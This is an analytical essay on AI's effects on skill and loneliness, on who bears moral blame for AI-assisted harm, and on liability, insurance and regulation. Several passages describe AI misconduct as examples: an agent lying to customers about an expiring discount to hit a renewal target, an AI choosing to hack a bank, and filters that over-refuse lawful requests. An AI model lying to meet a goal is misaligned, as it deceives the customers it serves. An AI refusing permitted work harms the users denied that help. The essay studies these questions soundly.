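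Employers and teachers can't judge someone's skill from work done with AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people consistently did better on logic puzzles with AI than they did alone afterwards.

### Emotional reliance

People can come to rely on a chatbot for company as well as for answers. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a trial in 2025 in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

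Those who used the chatbot most were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the reverse. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one makes people lonelier overall.

The assigned conditions had mixed effects. Voice initially seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones but tended to reduce emotional dependence, which goes against the idea that talking to a chatbot about your feelings makes you depend on it.

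Ibrahim and colleagues' study, which found that a sycophantic chatbot made human contact slightly less satisfying, lasted three weeks. Both studies were short compared with the relationships that some users of AI companions describe, so we can't learn much about those relationships from either.

### Telling amplification from delegation

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a way to distinguish help that builds on a person's ability from help that replaces it. They define amplification more strictly than most people do. The person and the AI together must do better than either would alone, and the person's own ability must not decline. They measure these conditions as follows:

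collaborative gain = (result together − better result alone) ÷ better result alone

drift = change in the person's unaided result ÷ time elapsed

In one example, an engineer diagnoses 70 percent of faults correctly, an AI diagnoses 80 percent, and the two together diagnose 92 percent. The gain over the AI alone is (92 − 80) ÷ 80, or 15 percent. If the engineer's unaided accuracy then falls to 60 percent over a year, the drift is −10 points a year, and the pairing no longer counts as amplification, even if the team still gets 92 percent right.

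They also propose a dependency ratio, which divides the AI's result alone by the result the user and the AI achieve together. In the example it is 0.87, which they class as "AI-dominated". This measure is less useful, because a good AI makes its user look dependent however much the user contributes. Even if the engineer and the AI together got every diagnosis right, the ratio would be 0.80, at the edge of the "AI-dominated" category.

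Di Santi and Florida tested the framework only on simulated people. Those who always used the AI lost nearly all their skill and did exactly as well as the AI alone, while those who never used it kept their skill but did much worse. Those who used it half the time kept much of their skill and came closer to the AI's results, but never beat them, even when the researchers prevented skill loss. The simulated people and the AI together beat the AI alone only when the researchers added a term that let human skill contribute directly to the joint result.

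Di Santi and Florida built skill loss into their simulation, so, as they acknowledge, it isn't evidence that AI erodes real skills. Their simulated people learned about 48 times as fast without AI as with it. In the results they report in detail, drift was close to zero for everyone, including those who had lost nearly all their skill. Presumably their skill had already fallen as far as it could by the final period, when the researchers measured drift. An employer who wants to use this measure should therefore test people before they start relying on the AI.

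Comparing a learner's score with an earlier one isn't enough to show whether an assistant helped. Suppose a student would improve from 40 to 70 by practising alone, but improves only from 40 to 50 with an assistant. Drift is positive, so the student seems to have benefited, but they scored 20 points lower than they would have without the assistant. Detecting that loss requires a comparison group, which the learning trials had. In those trials, people who asked for explanations or hints generally did better afterwards than people who asked for finished work, but we won't know how much of the difference is due to the kind of help until researchers assign it at random.

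## Who is morally responsible for an amplified use

AI systems can supply skills their users lack, change opinions, and act on one wish instead of another. Many people still hold users alone responsible for the results, because they think of AI as a tool. Their argument has three premises:

1. Tools have no aims or values of their own.
2. Users supply the aims.
3. Whoever supplies the aim answers for the result.

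It follows that users are responsible for the results. *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* describes how people extend this reasoning to inventions in general, arguing that nobody should hold back a new one because any blame for the consequences belongs to its users. The best-known version is the slogan "guns don't kill people, people do."

### Pitt's defence of neutral tools

In 2014, the philosopher Joseph Pitt published a full defence of the premise that tools have no values. According to Miller's reconstruction in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Pitt argues that an object could contain a value only if we could find the value by examining the object, and that we can't. Pitt imagines the plans for a road bridge and asks us to point to the value. The plans give the bridge's height, but that is only a number, like the depth of the roadbed. He also asks whose values an object would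 contain, since a university football stadium may mean prestige to the university's president and a step towards a professional career to the players.

Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, replies that Pitt treats artefacts as mere physical objects, when they also have functions, which is why a hammer can be defective. Historians and social scientists discover functions by ordinary research, and some functions are clearly moral matters. For example, the function of spikes on a city bench is to keep homeless people from sleeping there.

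Even if Pitt is right, his argument doesn't clear the makers of responsibility. He accepts that people build things with purposes in mind and denies only that those purposes are in the things themselves, so we can still judge the makers' purposes.

### How design shapes use

Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, argues against the premise that tools have no aims. In his example, a Chicago manufacturer in the 1880s spent about $500,000 on machines that made worse castings at a higher cost. He abandoned them after three years, but by then unskilled workers had replaced the skilled ones who organised the union, and the union was gone. The machines' purpose was to break the union, which their castings alone would not have shown.

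Winner's account of the mechanical tomato harvester is more useful here than his most famous example, a set of low bridges on Long Island, because nobody intended the harvester's harm. The bridges were supposedly designed to keep buses, and so poor and black New Yorkers, away from a beach, though historians dispute that story. The harvester cost over $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. The machine's size and price determined which growers had the option of buying it, which is an answer to the defence that the machine was neutral because growers chose to buy it.

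Verbeek (2006), in *Materializing Morality*, gives reasons to doubt that users supply the aims. Picking up a tool can change what a person wants. Someone who wanted to express anger or take revenge may, with a gun in hand, want to kill. A microwave may turn the wish to cook quickly into a habit of eating instant meals alone. Verbeek concludes that designers have a specific responsibility for the actions their products invite, though he admits that they can't fully predict use. The telephone, for example, began as an aid for people who were hard of hearing.

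Miller notes that people experience the same object differently. He carried a rifle through about three years of military service and felt as if he had a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, knew that he would sooner or later pull the trigger. Experiments can avoid relying on such impressions by measuring what people do. When Köbis and colleagues changed a program's controls, more people cheated. The philosopher David Morrow makes an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings either, which the technology-ethics institute IEET discusses. He holds that technologies are not always neutral, because they change how easy or hard our options are.

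Miller's own test is that an object embodies a value if it has a feature that a value-laden function requires and that nothing else could reasonably justify. A companion app programmed to reproach users who log off would probably meet this test. A feed that gives extra weight to replies might not, since the weight could also help friends find each other's questions.

The premise that whoever supplies the aim answers for the result is the weakest of the three, though neither Winner nor Verbeek needs to dispute it. If a man says he is going to burn down a house and a shopkeeper sells him petrol, most of us would blame them both, even though the shopkeeper doesn't share his aim.

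### The conditions of responsibility

If supplying the aim isn't the only ground for blame, we need to know what else counts. People usually consider four things:

- *Contribution*: whether someone's action or failure to act helped to cause the harm or made it worse.
- *Knowledge*: whether they foresaw the harm, or should have.
- *Control*: whether they could have prevented or reduced it.
- *A reasonable alternative*: whether they had a safer option at an acceptable cost.

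Intending the harm usually makes someone more blameworthy, but a person who meets all four conditions can be to blame without intending it.

A psychological theory called the Path Model of Blame uses similar ideas. It holds that blame for unintended harm depends on whether someone helped to cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it, and was able to. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested the theory by asking 199 Americans to divide fault in stories about AI. When participants thought one party had more of the duty and ability than another, they gave that party at least as much fault in 84 percent of comparisons, compared with 58 percent if the shares had been shuffled at random. But parties they rated the same on duty and ability received similar shares only 37 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent by chance. The conditions are therefore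 more useful for ranking people than for determining how much blame each deserves.

More than one person can be fully to blame for the same act, as when two people plan a robbery together. Showing that a developer is responsible therefore doesn't by itself excuse the user.

### When someone else makes the wrongful choice

Developers can argue that a criminal's decision comes between their work and the harm. In the classic account by the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, this seems persuasive because we tend to treat a free and deliberate human act as the cause of what follows, and earlier contributions as background. On their view, a free wrongful choice breaks the causal link between the harm and the person who provided the means.

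On the complicity view, knowingly helping a wrongdoer is wrong in itself, whoever makes the final choice. A locksmith who opens a door for someone they know to be a burglar is to blame, but one who teaches an evening class isn't to blame when a student turns out to be a burglar.

AI developers fall between the two locksmiths. Suppose an assistant writes 100 million business letters a day and one in 10,000 is part of a fraud (both figures are invented). The developer knows that the assistant will write about 10,000 such letters a day, but no employee knows which ones they are. The developer is therefore more like a business with a known hazard, which has a duty to take reasonable precautions, than an accomplice to each fraud. The duty is stronger when a model can recognise a wrongful request, as the models tested by Meguimtsop and Acuna often could. No one at the company has read the request,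 but the company could have built the system to act on what the model detected.

Sometimes the AI system itself makes the wrongful choice. A company can't easily call its product a mere tool and also say that the product's decision broke the chain of responsibility. If the system is a tool, responsibility for its choices traces back to the people who built it and put it to use. If its choices count as those of a separate agent, the premise that tools have no aims is false.

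### Three cases

When an AI system drafts the plan itself, the system's maker usually becomes more responsible for the result. Whether the user becomes less responsible depends on whether the user wanted that kind of result.

Suppose a man asks an assistant to write emails that trick pensioners into paying a fake tax bill. He meets every condition for moral responsibility, and he also intends the harm. The developer contributed too, and it could foresee that some people would use the assistant for fraud. Its share of the blame depends mostly on what else it could have done. Refusing requests that openly describe a fraud would affect almost no honest users, but refusing to write any letter about an unpaid bill would turn away thousands of legitimate businesses.

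If the assistant also picks the victims and invents the story, the man is hardly less to blame, because he asked for a fraud and got one. But the developer is more to blame, because its product supplied a scheme that the man might have been unable to design, and could have stopped at each additional step.

Suppose a phone company tells an agent to raise contract renewals by 20 percent, and the agent starts telling customers, falsely, that their discount ends at midnight. A manager who wrote that script would be lying. Because the agent came up with the lie, people at the company may not have intended it, but the company set the goal and could have read the messages or banned false claims. It also can't easily claim to be surprised, since experiments have shown vague goals leading to cheating. Heyndels similarly argues that designers can be to blame for their ignorance when many people will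 use something new and they haven't assessed the harm it might do.

*Beyond the prompt* (Benhammou, 2025) describes a theory of "imperfect delegation", which holds that handing a task to a machine is ideal only if what the machine does matches the person's goal. A sales target, for example, rarely states everything a company wants, such as keeping its customers' trust. An honest manager might overlook the gap, but one who keeps the instructions vague to avoid knowing how the machine meets the target is not much better than a liar. The developer shares the blame if its model lies where comparable models don't, because that shows the developer had a reasonable alternative.

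In the third case, a woman replies angrily to posts that insult her home town, and her feed fills with more of them. She contributed to this, but she didn't want it and probably didn't foresee it. Benhammou, writing about chatbots, calls such effects "user influence" and notes that many users don't know they have any. The company knows how replies affect the ranking and chooses how much they count, so it bears most of the responsibility for what her feed becomes. She is still responsible for what she wrote to other people. She would bear more responsibility for the feed if the company had clearly told her how replying affects it.

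A feed shapes what a user does from the start, because it shows her posts she never asked for. Suppose it also offers a ready-made insult that she can send with one tap. She is still responsible for sending it, but the company that runs the feed has helped write it and has made a hostile reply easier than a civil one.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Real cases usually involve several people. Suppose a benefits office wrongly rejects a claim. A supplier mislabelled some data, a developer trained a model on it, a consultant set the threshold for rejection, and a clerk approved the result. Each can truthfully say that the mistake would not have happened without the others. The difficulty of working out who is responsible in such cases is called the problem of many hands.

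People can still be responsible despite this difficulty, and we can ask what each person knew and could have done about their own part. If every part was reasonable but the combination was harmful, responsibility falls on whoever had the job of checking the whole system, or on those who set it up without giving anyone that job. Users can add to the confusion. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) warns that people may treat a system as a collaborator whose "judgments" they can defer to, and so become less vigilant.

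The responsibility gap is a deeper problem. A machine that learns may harm someone in a way its makers and users could neither predict nor control, and then no person meets the conditions of responsibility. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, credits the term to Andreas Matthias, who introduced it in 2004.

One reply is that people don't have to foresee the exact event to be to blame for it. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but they are still to blame. A developer or deployer can likewise be to blame for releasing a system whose behaviour it knows it can't predict. This closes much of the responsibility gap, but it doesn't cover harm that nobody could have foreseen or prevented with reasonable care. In those cases it seems right to say that nobody is to blame, as with a drug's undetectable side effect, though someone may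 still owe the victim compensation.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) argues that models aren't moral agents and that responsibility lies with the people who design, evaluate, deploy and govern them.

Susienka identifies a different gap, which remains even when an AI system makes the correct decision. Someone facing life in prison deserves a human being who appreciates what the sentence means for them and takes responsibility for it. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of such decisions, but it hardly applies to most of what assistants and feeds do.

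Keeping a person in charge can also create a scapegoat. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how blame falls on the nearest human operator, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. For example, an employee who has to approve 400 AI-written letters in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If a bad letter gets through, the employee's name is on it, even though they didn't have time to check it properly. Benhammou describes a similar problem when an employer requires people to use AI and then holds them responsible for decisions they couldn't control. A person's signature doesn't prove that they had the time or authority to prevent the harm.

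### Responsible users and responsible design

In *It's Not the AI*, Steffen, Lee and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on the user. They argue that AI amplifies human weaknesses such as the love of convenience and the craving for certainty, so each of us must learn to use it wisely. Their ten commandments include limiting dependence on AI, treating its output as a proposal to verify, and settling who is accountable before acting. They also give organisations some responsibility, asking them to audit their systems for bias and set up governance boards.

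This is good advice, but their own account suggests it is hard to follow. They say that AI gradually wears down critical awareness and that non-experts find it nearly impossible to tell what sounds right from what is right. If so, many users lack the knowledge and control that would make them fully responsible. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that listeners could hardly tell when an AI was making false claims.

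*How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) objects to shifting responsibility onto users on political as well as moral grounds. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the company wants to trust adults "to be responsible with the tool". Maitra and colleagues reply that companies design chatbots to sound confident, then add a small warning that the chatbots make mistakes, which leaves users to do the checking. They also cite research showing that attention to personal choices in climate debates often crowded out attention to laws and institutions. It is less certain whether this happens in debates about AI.

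Maitra and colleagues don't excuse individual misuse, and they agree that courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited cases an AI had made up. Lawyers are trained and obliged to check citations, but a teenager talking to a companion app has no such training or duty, so a warning label shifts much less responsibility from the company to the user.

### How people divide the blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States about a fictional bank robbery by computer. The researchers varied who gave the order and who decided to commit the crime. Participants rated each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

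| What happens in the story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person orders the AI to hack a bank | 87 | 47 |
| The person asks the AI to make money quickly, and it decides to hack a bank | 50 | 74 |
| The AI orders the person to hack a bank | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks the person to make money quickly, and they decide to hack a bank | 94 | 26 |

People blamed the user much less when the AI chose the crime, which fits the case of the vague sales goal. They also blamed a human more than an AI in the same role, so following an AI's orders doesn't seem to be a good excuse.

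Some of the ratings are harder to justify. In another version, the user only told the AI about his political plans and his wish to raise money for a campaign, and the AI came up with both the goal and the crime. Participants still rated his blame at 49, about the same as when he had asked for quick money. This may be a small example of the moral crumple zone, or participants may have chosen the middle of the scale because they weren't sure.

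When the researchers added a developer to the story, participants blamed it heavily. Its rating was about 78 when the developer had discovered that its AI could attack banks and released it anyway, and about 82 when the developer hadn't run the tests. The two stories also differed in what the user asked for, but participants clearly didn't accept not testing as an excuse. They held someone responsible even when the AI had chosen the crime itself, so they saw no responsibility gap.

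The user's blame also depended on how many other parties the story mentioned. In the version with the vague request, it fell from 50 to 28 when the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, even though the user had done the same thing. These ratings came from separately recruited groups, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the result suggests that describing the technology in more detail can lead people to blame its user less.

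In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, participants had to divide 100 percent of the fault, as jurors might. At first they could assign some of it to the AI system, and 36 percent did so in at least one story. Participants who saw the AI systems they used as humanlike, able to plan or feel, were hardly more likely to blame the one in the story.

The researchers then told all the participants that an AI system can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the blame again. Three who had first given identical answers about a leaked manuscript changed them in very different ways.

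| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| A third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

One participant gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company that deployed it. Another divided it roughly in proportion to the blame everyone already had. The third reduced the deployer's share and more than doubled the victim's.

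In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73 percent), participants moved blame to the victim, the user or both. Much of this shift only divided the AI's share of the blame proportionally, but in about 27 percent of the judgements the victim or user received more than a proportional share. The study had no comparison group that answered twice with the AI still included, so some participants may simply have changed their minds. Still, people who blame a machine don't always transfer that blame to the company behind it when they learn that the machine can't be at fault.

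## Which division of liability prevents the most harm

Economists who study accidents ask who should pay for a harm so that less of it happens in future. Moral blame depends instead on what people intended, knew and could have done. A fraudster may therefore deserve most of the blame while the developer of his chatbot has to pay, because the developer could have prevented the fraud at the lowest cost. On the economists' approach, whether the chatbot amplified the fraudster's aim or changed it matters only if that affects who could have prevented the harm.

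The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider". Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that he wanted simple rules that made this party pay without any inquiry into fault. The rules were meant to minimise the total cost of injuries, preventing them, spreading risk, and running the legal system. Since prevention is one of the costs, a precaution is worth taking only if it reduces expected harm by more than it costs.

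### A worked case

In an invented example, one session in 100,000 with an AI agent causes $1 million of harm to a stranger, so the expected harm is $10 a session. The developer could run a filter that costs $2 a session and prevents 60 percent of the harm. The deployer could add a check that costs $1 a session and prevents 20 percent of whatever harm remains.

| Precautions | Cost per session | Remaining expected harm | Total |
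|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Deployer's check | $1 | $8.00 | $9.00 |
| Developer's filter | $2 | $4.00 | $6.00 |
| Both | $3 | $3.20 | $6.20 |

Using only the developer's filter gives the lowest total cost. The deployer's check costs $1 and would prevent $2 of harm without the filter, but it prevents only 80 cents of harm once the filter is in place, so it isn't worth adding. The filter costs twice as much as the check but prevents three times as much harm, which makes the developer the cheapest cost avoider.

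### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, people pay for harm they cause only if they failed to take reasonable care. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* explains a well-known test from the American judge Learned Hand, which treats people as negligent if they omit a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm. Under strict liability, people pay for harm they cause however careful they were.

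Either rule would lead a well-informed developer to install the filter. Under strict liability, installing it cuts the developer's costs from $10 a session to $6. Under negligence, the developer pays damages only if it leaves the filter out. The remaining $4 of harm falls on the developer under strict liability and on the victims under negligence.

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that the choice between these two rules affects how much of a risky activity takes place. Taxi drivers who are liable only for carelessness will drive carefully, but their fares won't cover the accidents that careful drivers still cause, so people will take too many taxis. Similarly, suppose an AI session costs $1 to run and $2 to make reasonably safe, and still causes an average of $4 in harm. A competitive developer would charge $3 under negligence and $7 under strict liability.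 Someone who values a session at $5 would buy it under negligence, although it costs society $7.

The comparison between negligence and strict liability changes when the victims are the customers. Diners who know the risk of food poisoning consider it when deciding whether to eat out, so negligence works well enough. If they underestimate the risk, they eat out too often. Many chatbot users seem to underestimate their risk too, since they can hardly tell when a chatbot is misleading them. This strengthens the case for strict liability, at least for harms that money can compensate.

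Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can give both the people who cause accidents and their victims the right incentives. To choose the right amount of a risky activity, each would have to bear all the losses, and no such rule can make both do so.

### Users who cannot pay

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance per session of causing $1 million in harm. A user with $50,000 can't pay $1 million in damages, so even if a lawsuit would take everything they own, their expected loss is only 50 cents a session. Suppose they could halve the chance of harm by reading the agent's plan, which takes a minute of their time, worth $1. That would prevent $5 of expected harm but save them only 25 cents, so a purely selfish user wouldn't read it.

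*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses injurers like this, who can't pay the full amount they owe. Companies can be judgment-proof too. If a disaster would cost ten times what a developer is worth, the developer can lose at most a tenth of that amount.

Compulsory insurance can restore some of the missing incentive. Full cover would cost a user about $10 a session, but an insurer that could see who read the agent's plans could charge those users $5. Reading the plan would then save the user $5 instead of 25 cents. The insurance has to be compulsory because people who can't pay damages have little reason to insure against them.

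The insurer must also be able to observe how careful its customers are. Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005) found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't. If every user pays the same premium, a user no longer saves even the 25 cents by reading the plan.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental damage which found that companies take less care when they can't pay for the harm, and that compulsory insurance can help. Insurers can also pay for research that no single customer would fund, as American car insurers did when they set up an institute to rate how well cars withstand crashes. For AI, Trout recommends compulsory cover for catastrophic risks only, ideally from a specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. Trout works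 for a company that insures AI, so has an interest in the idea. Insurance can't deter a fraudster, because nobody can insure against their own deliberate wrongdoing.

### Sharing liability along the supply chain

Dividing the damages among several parties can leave each with too little reason to prevent the harm. In the worked case, the developer gains from the $2 filter only if it bears more than a third of the harm. If courts always charged it a quarter, the filter would save it only $1.50 in damages, so it wouldn't install one. Giving a party no share is worse. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, a party that could reduce the harm but doesn't have to pay for it will invest too little in prevention. Under a negligence rule, courts can avoid this problem by asking whether each party left out a worthwhile precaution.

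Companies can also shift costs among themselves through prices. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The agencies pay for accidents, and the developer benefits from a safer AI model only through the fees it negotiates with them, so it may invest too little in safety. Making the developer liable instead leads to similar results, presumably because the fees change to reflect who is liable.

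*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a similar model and suggests that weak safety rules for deployers alone can make AI less safe, but that suitable standards for both developers and deployers can benefit everyone. The harmful effect didn't appear in Tsoy's model, which includes competition among deployers, so it may depend on how the market works. We can't tell from either model how real companies would respond.

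### Proposals to make developers pay

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, wants developers of the most powerful models to be strictly liable for catastrophes. Under its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, victims could recover the full amount from any developer that helped build the AI model. The institute (2026) argues that victims can't be expected to prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories.

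Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, also gives liability the main role, while others would use it to fill gaps until regulation arrives. A Harvard (2026) event notice outlines a framework in which Weil combines strict liability with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. Punitive damages, which courts add to compensation, would address risks too large to insure. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would make AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damage to give them a reason to monitor one another.

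*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead proposes protecting developers from liability for their customers' misuse if they obtain certificates from government-supervised private bodies. In the worked case, this would remove the developer's financial reason to install the filter, so the certifying body would have to require it.

One objection to developer liability is that it would make everyone else careless. The objection has little force for a user who had only 50 cents at stake, but more for a bank or hospital, which can pay damages and knows its own systems better than the developer does. The Institute's bill would exempt deployers and users from its own rule, but they could still be sued for ordinary negligence. Developers could also make safety checks a condition of access to their models.

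### What the filter blocks by mistake

The worked case has so far assumed that the filter stops only harmful sessions. Suppose it also blocks 3 percent of lawful sessions, each worth $100 to the user and the developer together. That adds $3 to its cost, for a total of $5, which is still less than the $6 of harm it prevents. If it blocks 5 percent, the total is $7, and society would be better off without the filter.

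The deployer's check can become the better choice while the filter still pays for itself. At 3 percent, the filter and the check each leave society $1 a session better off than no precautions. Above 3 percent, the deployer becomes the cheapest cost avoider, as long as its check doesn't also block lawful sessions.

A strictly liable developer might install the filter even if it refuses 5 percent of sessions. If the developer earns $10 a session, those refusals cost it an average of 50 cents per session. The filter then costs the developer $2.50 and saves it $6 in damages, while users bear the other $4.50 of the cost.

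*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan) defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers. Its main objection to liability without fault is that developers may make their models withhold useful information. For example, a user might ask which doses of a common medicine are safe and which are unsafe. A developer that has to pay whenever someone uses the answer to harm themselves may train its model to say too little to everyone else. Under negligence, it would pay only if giving the answer was unjustified.

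Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, replies that governments should subsidise activities that benefit others and keep strict liability for the harm those activities cause. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change what the model refuses. In the worked case, a yearly grant wouldn't change the developer's reasons for installing the filter. A payment for each lawful session the developer allowed would work, but the government would need to know which sessions were lawful and what they were worth.

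Courts would need much of the same information to apply the negligence rule well, and the developer holds most of it. Ramakrishnan proposes that if a model does something plainly unacceptable, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, the jury could infer negligence without further proof. That would partly address the Future of Life Institute's complaint about hidden evidence, but it would not help when the failure is harder to recognise.

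### Risks that nobody can measure

Strict liability may not avoid this problem. The developer does the calculation and the court only has to establish who caused the harm, but the developer may not know the risk either. Leaving wrongful refusals aside, the $2 filter is worthwhile if harm occurs more often than once in 300,000 sessions. An estimate for a kind of disaster that has never happened could easily be wrong by much more than a factor of three.

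Ramakrishnan warns that liability may also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society relies on them to do so. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' safety work before any harm occurs, whatever liability rule applies afterwards.

### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), it loses most of its control over the model. A filter on the developer's servers doesn't cover copies run elsewhere, and people with modest technical skill can train away the model's own safeguards. If the $2 filter then prevents only 5 percent of the harm, it saves 50 cents. The developer can't recall the copies, so the important precaution is deciding whether to publish.

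The Future of Life Institute's bill would make developers liable for foreseeable catastrophes that a published model, or any model derived from it, causes within five years. This would discourage dangerous releases but could also prevent useful ones. Ramakrishnan notes that publication lets outside researchers study a model's safety and may reduce the power of a few large companies.

Suppose publishing a model would earn its developer $20 million, benefit other people by $100 million and cause $50 million of harm. A strictly liable developer would keep the model private, although society would gain $70 million from its release. If the benefit to others were $10 million, keeping the model private would be right. The developer makes the same choice in both cases because it doesn't receive the benefit to others. A court applying a negligence rule could distinguish the two cases if it could estimate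 that benefit.

Liability also has less effect on developers that have few assets or are beyond the reach of the victims' courts. If such a developer has already published a model, the release of another equally capable one may add little harm.

### The numbers that would decide the matter

If the filter refuses 3 percent of lawful sessions, fairly small changes in the figures would make it a bad investment for society. Each row below changes only one figure.

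| Quantity | In the example | The filter costs more than it saves if this is |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of harm | 1 in 100,000 sessions | Rarer than 1 in 120,000 |
| Share of harm the filter prevents | 60% | Below 50% |
| Share of lawful sessions it refuses | 3% | Above 4% |
| Value of a lawful session | $100 | Above about $133 |

The refusal rate is the easiest to measure. In Meguimtsop and Acuna's tests, models refused 2 to 6 percent of legitimate requests, depending on the instructions the models were given, so realistic rates could be above or below the limit.

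The share of harm prevented is harder to measure, because some of the people a filter stops will use another model. If a third of them succeed elsewhere, the filter prevents 40 percent of the harm instead of 60 and is no longer worth its cost. Trials that compare a new model with those already available can help estimate the size of this effect. Estimating the frequency of harm requires reliable records of incidents, which insurers might eventually have from their claims.

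Choosing between liability rules also requires knowing how much each would change the behaviour of developers, deployers and users. If one American state adopted strict liability and a similar state didn't, researchers could compare the results. They would probably learn more about local deployers than about developers, which tend to offer the same model in both states.

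## How laws and contracts divide duties in advance

Liability rules make companies pay after a harm, but leave them to work out what they should have done to prevent it. Contracts and regulations give more specific instructions beforehand. Most of these instructions depend on whether a company counts as the developer or the deployer.

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory sells access to its model. A software company uses the model to build a careers assistant, and a supermarket chain puts the assistant on its website, where job applicants ask it about pay and working hours.

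### Usage policies and indemnities

Private companies set the first rules. Developers publish usage policies that ban uses such as fraud and malware, and some add conditions for sensitive work, such as having a qualified person review medical advice. The software company has to accept the laboratory's policy to get access, and it puts similar rules in its contract with the supermarket. In its website terms, the supermarket tells applicants not to misuse the assistant and warns them that it makes mistakes.

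A developer can enforce its policy quickly because it can close an account without going to court. But it can act only on misuse it detects, and it can't switch off downloaded copies of a model. The applicants usually can't enforce the policy, since they aren't parties to the contract between the companies.

Contracts also determine which company ends up paying. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. AI developers often promise to defend their business customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright, as long as the customer followed the rules. In return, customers often promise to cover claims arising from their own products or from breaches of the usage policy.

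Suppose the assistant wrongly tells an applicant with severe asthma that a warehouse job is safe, and they fall seriously ill on their first shift. The applicant wins $500,000 from the supermarket. The software company has agreed to share such losses, but only up to a year's fees of $60,000. The laboratory's indemnity covers only copyright claims, so it pays nothing and the supermarket bears the other $440,000. The contracts divided the loss according to the companies' bargaining power, which may have little to do with who could have prevented the mistake.

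### One model with two sets of safeguards

Developers can also vary what a model will do depending on who is using it. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Anthropic split the previous generation the same way, and *Behold Mythos!* describes those two models as identical apart from the limits on Fable.

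Tiered access is one way to help security testers without also helping criminals who ask the same question. Suppose 1,000 people want help writing code that breaks into a computer. A hundred are criminals, and 900 do lawful security work, 600 of them for approved organisations. If everyone gets the strict version, all 900 lawful users meet refusals. If approved organisations get a less strict version, only 300 do, and the criminals are no better off unless they get into an approved organisation or steal a login. The 300 are likely to be students, freelancers and people at small firms, who may find it harder to get approval.

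The developer still has to decide how strict the general version should be. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* mentions an earlier update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false positives, so the first filter presumably blocked some harmless requests.

A company can change its private rules whenever it likes. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, makes this objection in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) to the child-safety features that Google and OpenAI have adopted voluntarily. Its point about incentives is sound, because a company that drops an expensive safeguard may gain customers from one that keeps it.

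### Roles under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most detailed attempt to assign duties along the supply chain. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines a provider as a person or organization that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is one that uses a system under its own authority, except in a "personal non-professional activity".

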